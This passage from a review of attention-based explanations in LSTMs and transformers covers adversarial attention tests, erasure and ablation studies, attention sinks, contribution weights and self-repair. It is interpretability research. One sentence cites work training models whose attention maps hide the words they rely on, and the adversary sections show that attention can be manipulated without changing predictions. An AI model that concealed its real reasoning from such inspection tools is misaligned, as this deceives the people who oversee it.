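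The next test asks whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a trained LSTM model, froze them, and used them to weight the words in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. They compared these weights with uniform weights, with weights that the simple network learned for itself, and with adversarial weights from the trained adversary described below. The F1 scores were:

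| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better on all four datasets with the LSTM model's weights than with weights it learned itself. Adversarial weights did much worse, except on the anemia dataset, where they were closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something about word importance that does not depend on the particular model.

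This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM's decisions. The adversary whose weights gave the simple network 0.700 on IMDb had itself scored 0.905 with the same weights. It could do so because its encoder can move evidence to the positions it attends to, whereas the simple network sees only the word at each position. The test measures whether the weights pick out informative words, so a model's weights could fail it and still accurately describe which vectors that model used.

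### A trained adversary

The last test answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own demand for a complete alternative model. They trained an adversary $a$ to imitate the predictions of the base model $b$ while attending differently, with this loss for each text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TV}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. Training minimises the loss, so it favours similar predictions and different attention weights, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the weights differ. Because one set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary is much more constrained than a separate search for each text.

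For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter report the adversary with the best F1 among those whose attention differed from the base model's by an average divergence of at least 0.4:

| Dataset | F1 of base model | F1 of adversary | Difference in predictions (TV) | Difference in attention (JS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
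| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So adversaries exist even under the stricter rules, and they are as accurate as the originals. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results, one IMDb adversary had a divergence of 0.615, near the maximum, but its predictions differed from the base model's by an average of only 0.022. Even an imitator with no incentive to attend differently differed by 0.011. Diabetes was again harder to manipulate, and pushing the divergence to 0.646 reduced F1 to 0.690, below the score with uniform weights.

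Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the difference in predictions against the difference in attention as $\lambda$ increased. In most of the curves, predictions changed little until attention had changed a lot, which they acknowledge supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They still object that the separate searches reached far more extreme weights for the same change in predictions. For one review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several. They say their results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

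In a joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe add that even a steeply rising curve is ambiguous. The steep rise suggests that attention is hard to manipulate, but the differences in predictions are small throughout and the variation between seeds is high, which counts against attention as a faithful explanation.

Later work found limits to these adversaries. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention on question-answering and inference tasks. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), adversarial attention changed predictions more when the original model had been trained to keep information about each word in that word's vector. But in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), researchers trained models whose attention maps hide words the models rely on.

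### Different assumptions about faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to assumptions that neither side had fully spelled out. Jain and Wallace assume that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so a faithful method should not give very different explanations for the same decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a faithful method should give both models the same explanation, and a successful adversary is a counterexample to the method's faithfulness.

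Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse either assumption. The second is especially doubtful because two networks can surely reach the same answers in different ways, in which case faithful heatmaps ought to differ. A trained adversary therefore shows that predictions alone do not determine attention, but not that the base model's attention misrepresents how that model works.

### Which objections reach the erasure tests

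Wiegreffe and Pinter directed their objections at Jain and Wallace and did not examine Serrano and Smith's experiments. Any application of those objections to the erasure tests is an inference from how the tests work.

The uniqueness objection does not apply to Serrano and Smith, who never require attention to give the only possible explanation. If erasing either of two sets of words would flip the decision, and erasing any smaller set would not, attention passes their test by ranking either set first.

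The objection about detaching weights from the model partly applies to erasure, because erasure renormalises the remaining weights. Keeping their original proportions is a milder intervention than inventing new weights, but the distortion grows as more items are erased. Once items holding 90% of the attention are gone, every remaining weight is ten times its original size. This distortion makes the absolute number of erasures hard to interpret. It affects the comparison between rankings less, because every ranking undergoes the same kind of intervention.

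Serrano and Smith did not test whether their tasks needed attention. The closest evidence comes from Vashishth and colleagues, who trained the same kind of hierarchical model on Yelp reviews. Training it with uniform attention weights lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so by Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard Yelp would be a poor test case. But imposing uniform weights on the normally trained model lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, so that model depended on its attention weights, and a ranking test of those weights is still informative.

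The choice of task may nevertheless have affected the result. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) applied the same erasure test to other LSTM models. In ordinary classifiers, decisions again flipped only after many erasures in order of attention. They flipped after far fewer erasures in question answering and in classifiers with encoders modified to make the vectors within a text less alike.

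## What attention weights and erasure tests show in transformers

Serrano and Smith's classifiers used a single weighted sum, but a transformer computes many for every token (a word or part of a word). Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 512 sets of attention weights for each token. A heatmap therefore has to show one head out of hundreds, or an average over many. Each layer adds its heads' results to the token's existing vector, and the heads in the next layer attend to these updated vectors.

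Each layer also mixes the vectors, so the weight on a position is even weaker evidence about the word there. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) measured this mixing in small text classifiers, using gradients to estimate how much each input word influenced each internal vector. On a scale from 0, where one word has all the influence, to 1, where all words have equal influence, the transformers averaged 0.76 on IMDB, 0.73 on SST and 0.48 on 20 Newsgroups. The recurrent models averaged between 0.71 and 0.93, so the problem that the 2019 papers found also affects transformers. Forcing many attention weights to exactly zero gave a cleaner heatmap but made the weights agree less with gradients.

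### Value vectors and attention sinks

A head does not average the tokens' vectors as they stand. It first multiplies each one by learned matrices, and the attention weights apply to the resulting value vectors. If $\tilde v_j^{(h)}$ is the value vector of token $j$ in head $h$, the layer's output at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, \tilde v_j^{(h)}$$

The inner sum stops at $i$ because a model that generates text can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. A value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to this sum, even if its weight is large. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and proposed multiplying each weight by the length of its vector.

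Direction matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors into one measure of what token $j$ contributes:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The fraction is the length of the value vector relative to that of the output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions add up to 1 across all heads and tokens, but unlike attention weights they can be negative. In the "truly awful film" example, the three words contribute 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04, although "truly" gets almost a quarter of the attention.

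The gap is much wider for attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but add little content. The sink is usually the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token received 71% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14% of the contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the figures were 63% and 24%. In the larger model, attention weights explained only 8% of the variance in contributions for first tokens, compared with 45% for all other tokens. For those other tokens, multiplying the weights by the cosine raised the figure to 83%.

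Researchers had mostly seen sinks as places for a head to put unneeded attention. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks also cancel other tokens' contributions. The first token's value vector tends to point slightly away from the others, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the others have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Attention to the first token therefore counteracts the push in a shared direction that many small weights on ordinary tokens would otherwise produce.

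Suppose "truly awful film" follows a sink with the value vector (−0.4, −0.2). Without the sink, the weighted sum has a length of 3.3. If the sink gets 70% of the attention, the length falls to 0.68, and at 88% it is almost zero. At 100% the length rises to 0.45, because only the sink's vector is left. Cunningham and Cirone found the same pattern in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where outputs were shortest when the sink had a large share of the attention but not all of it. When they shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse.

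### Removing tokens from four language models

Cunningham and Cirone tested which of four measures best identifies important tokens. The measures were the raw attention weight, the weight times the length of the value vector, that product divided by the length of the output, and the absolute contribution. The researchers ran the tests on Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using school mathematics problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens.

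For every head, they scored each token by averaging the measure over all the positions that could attend to it. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero at every layer, without renormalising the attention weights, and recorded the change in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the ranking is good, removing these tokens should raise perplexity sharply. They also removed the lowest-scoring tokens, which should make little difference.

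Raw attention ranked tokens worst on both tests, and contribution weights ranked them best. Each added piece of information improved the ranking, and direction improved it most. Contribution weights also did best when Cunningham and Cirone removed low-ranked tokens from LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on four standard benchmarks. The advantage was less consistent when they ranked tokens across all layers together rather than within each layer.

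However, Cunningham and Cirone excluded sink tokens from removal in the main test because deleting them does disproportionate damage, which would obscure the importance of tokens that carry meaning. They identified sinks as tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the start-of-text token. When they allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They describe this as attention "erroneously" identifying sinks as the most critical tokens.

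That reading is questionable, because the test counts a large rise in perplexity as a success. By that standard, attention weights correctly ranked the sinks as important. Leaving the sinks out makes sense for finding which words supplied the content of a prediction, but it builds that definition of importance into the test. A sink can have a large weight, a small contribution and a large effect when removed, and no single ranking captures all three. Contribution weights did not handle every sink well either. Most of the measures ranked some of Qwen3-8B's several sinks low, so the model's predictions deteriorated early when the low-ranked tokens were removed.

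### Learning which heads to use

Attention weights can still contain good evidence about importance if some heads are much more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a model answering a question about a footballer's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances in the text, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads gives the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

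Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a source $s$, which may be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 random erasures in each, hiding every source with a probability of one half. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the original answer changed. After that, scoring a new answer requires no erasures at all.

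Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It predicted the effects of erasure about as well as methods that make many erasures for every new example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also beat a gradient ranking, whereas gradients usually beat attention in Serrano and Smith's models with encoders. The two gradient rankings differ, however, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the size of the gradient but not its sign.

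This is the best evidence that attention can indicate importance in language models. It does not show that ordinary heatmaps are reliable, because AT2 needs tens of thousands of erasures to learn which heads to use. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using the attention from each of 1,152 heads as a separate input to the predictor.

### Changing the weights in one layer or in all of them

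Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried a procedure close to Serrano and Smith's on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They wanted to know which earlier steps made a later step likely. Their main method deletes each step from the text and runs the model again. In an alternative that takes less compute, they set the attention weights on a step to zero in one layer, renormalised the rest, and estimated the effect on the output with a shortcut that skips most of the later layers.

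They judged each ranking by deleting its top steps from the text, up to a fifth of the total, and measuring how much less likely the later step became. Higher scores are better. On school mathematics problems, with a reasoning model based on Llama-8B, the main method scored 231 and the attention method scored 107, even in the best layer they found. The gap was similar or larger in the other three models. Changing one layer leaves the step visible to every other layer, and later vectors may already contain its information. The shortcut may also lose accuracy, so the result does not show that the attention weights themselves are at fault. The comparison also favours the main method, which deletes text in the same way as the test.

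Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention instead of removing it. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, they raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four language models, which increased the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly, OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones, and LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes a model's processing without driving it.

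The evidence for this conclusion is weak. They confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions away. Their main text also doesn't make clear whether the "degradation" they report means worse predictions or, as they define it elsewhere, a fall in attention with distance. Boosting attention to all these tokens might not help even if attention weights are accurate, because the model may already give them as much attention as is useful.

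Dangal and Shakya also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. But in their figures, attention fell most in GPT-2, which picked out the right fact in 10% of trials at 80 tokens, less in LLaMA-3.2-1B (58.5%) and least in OPT-1.3B (84%). This is the order one would expect if attention mattered, although three models of different sizes are not enough to settle the question.

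### Self-repair

Most of these studies judge importance by removing something and measuring the change. In a transformer, the change can be small because later components make up for the loss. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair and have studied it mainly by ablation, which removes a component such as an attention head instead of part of the text.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared a head's direct effect with its ablation effect. The direct effect is how much the head's output by itself raises the logit of the correct next token (the model's score for that token before the final softmax). The ablation effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair has restored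 0.3.

They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Self-repair is partly due to the model rescaling its final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. Ablating a head often shortens that vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Some neurons also contribute by partly cancelling a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head can also switch off the neuron, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, where two heads that normally suppress repeated words accounted for 39% of the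 self-repair when three name-copying heads were ablated.

A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component was unimportant. Self-repair is less of a worry for Serrano and Smith's results, because their classifiers had almost nothing after the final attention layer that could compensate for an erasure. But if an item is erased from one middle layer of a transformer, every later layer can compensate.

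Ablation can also put a model into an internal state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that the model may then behave erratically, and that some self-repair may be a by-product of these unnatural states. They recommend against ablating with zeros, which changes the size of the final vector most. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a less disruptive method, giving a head equal weights on all the tokens it can attend to. The head then no longer favours some tokens over others, but its output is still an average of real value vectors.

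### Controls for ablating a head

Even a standard ablation can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and the model has to predict the fourth.

GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads and then mixes them with a matrix. To ablate one head, the experimenter must set its output to zero before the mixing. Huang found that an existing program set a slice to zero after the mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution. Across the 144 heads, the effects of the incorrect and correct ablations had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

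Accuracy was also a poor measure of the damage. GPT-2 small scored 0% on an arithmetic task used for comparison, so ablation could not lower its score. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head could make the correct answer much less probable without changing the model's output. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer in nats (natural-log units). A loss of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

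Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats, or about 3%, for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 nats for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect as the chosen set.

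These heads clearly mattered for copying, but they may have mattered for everything else too. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where damage can affect all later processing. For the chosen heads, Huang found that the loss on copying was 0.139 nats larger than the loss on arithmetic. About 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a repeat with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and 27% of random sets matched it. The heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. Huang set heads to zero throughout and did not check whether a gentler ablation would give the same results.

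### Training a model on the erasures

An alternative to gentler erasure is to train the model on inputs with words erased. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose, as a condition for a faithful explanation, that an erasure is valid only if training prepared the model for the kind of state it creates. They built an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, at the company Guide Labs. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the words, from none to all, and the model learns to fill the gaps. To measure a word's importance, a user replaces it with the same mask token and records the change in the output's logit. Earlier work used masking in fine-tuning, and Madsen and colleagues use it throughout training.

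The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests the loss of ability is modest, though the design also includes other changes meant to make the model interpretable.

Training a model on masked text makes erasure results easier to trust, but it does not solve the problem of redundancy. The approach also cannot explain an existing model, because fine-tuning on masked text would change that model.
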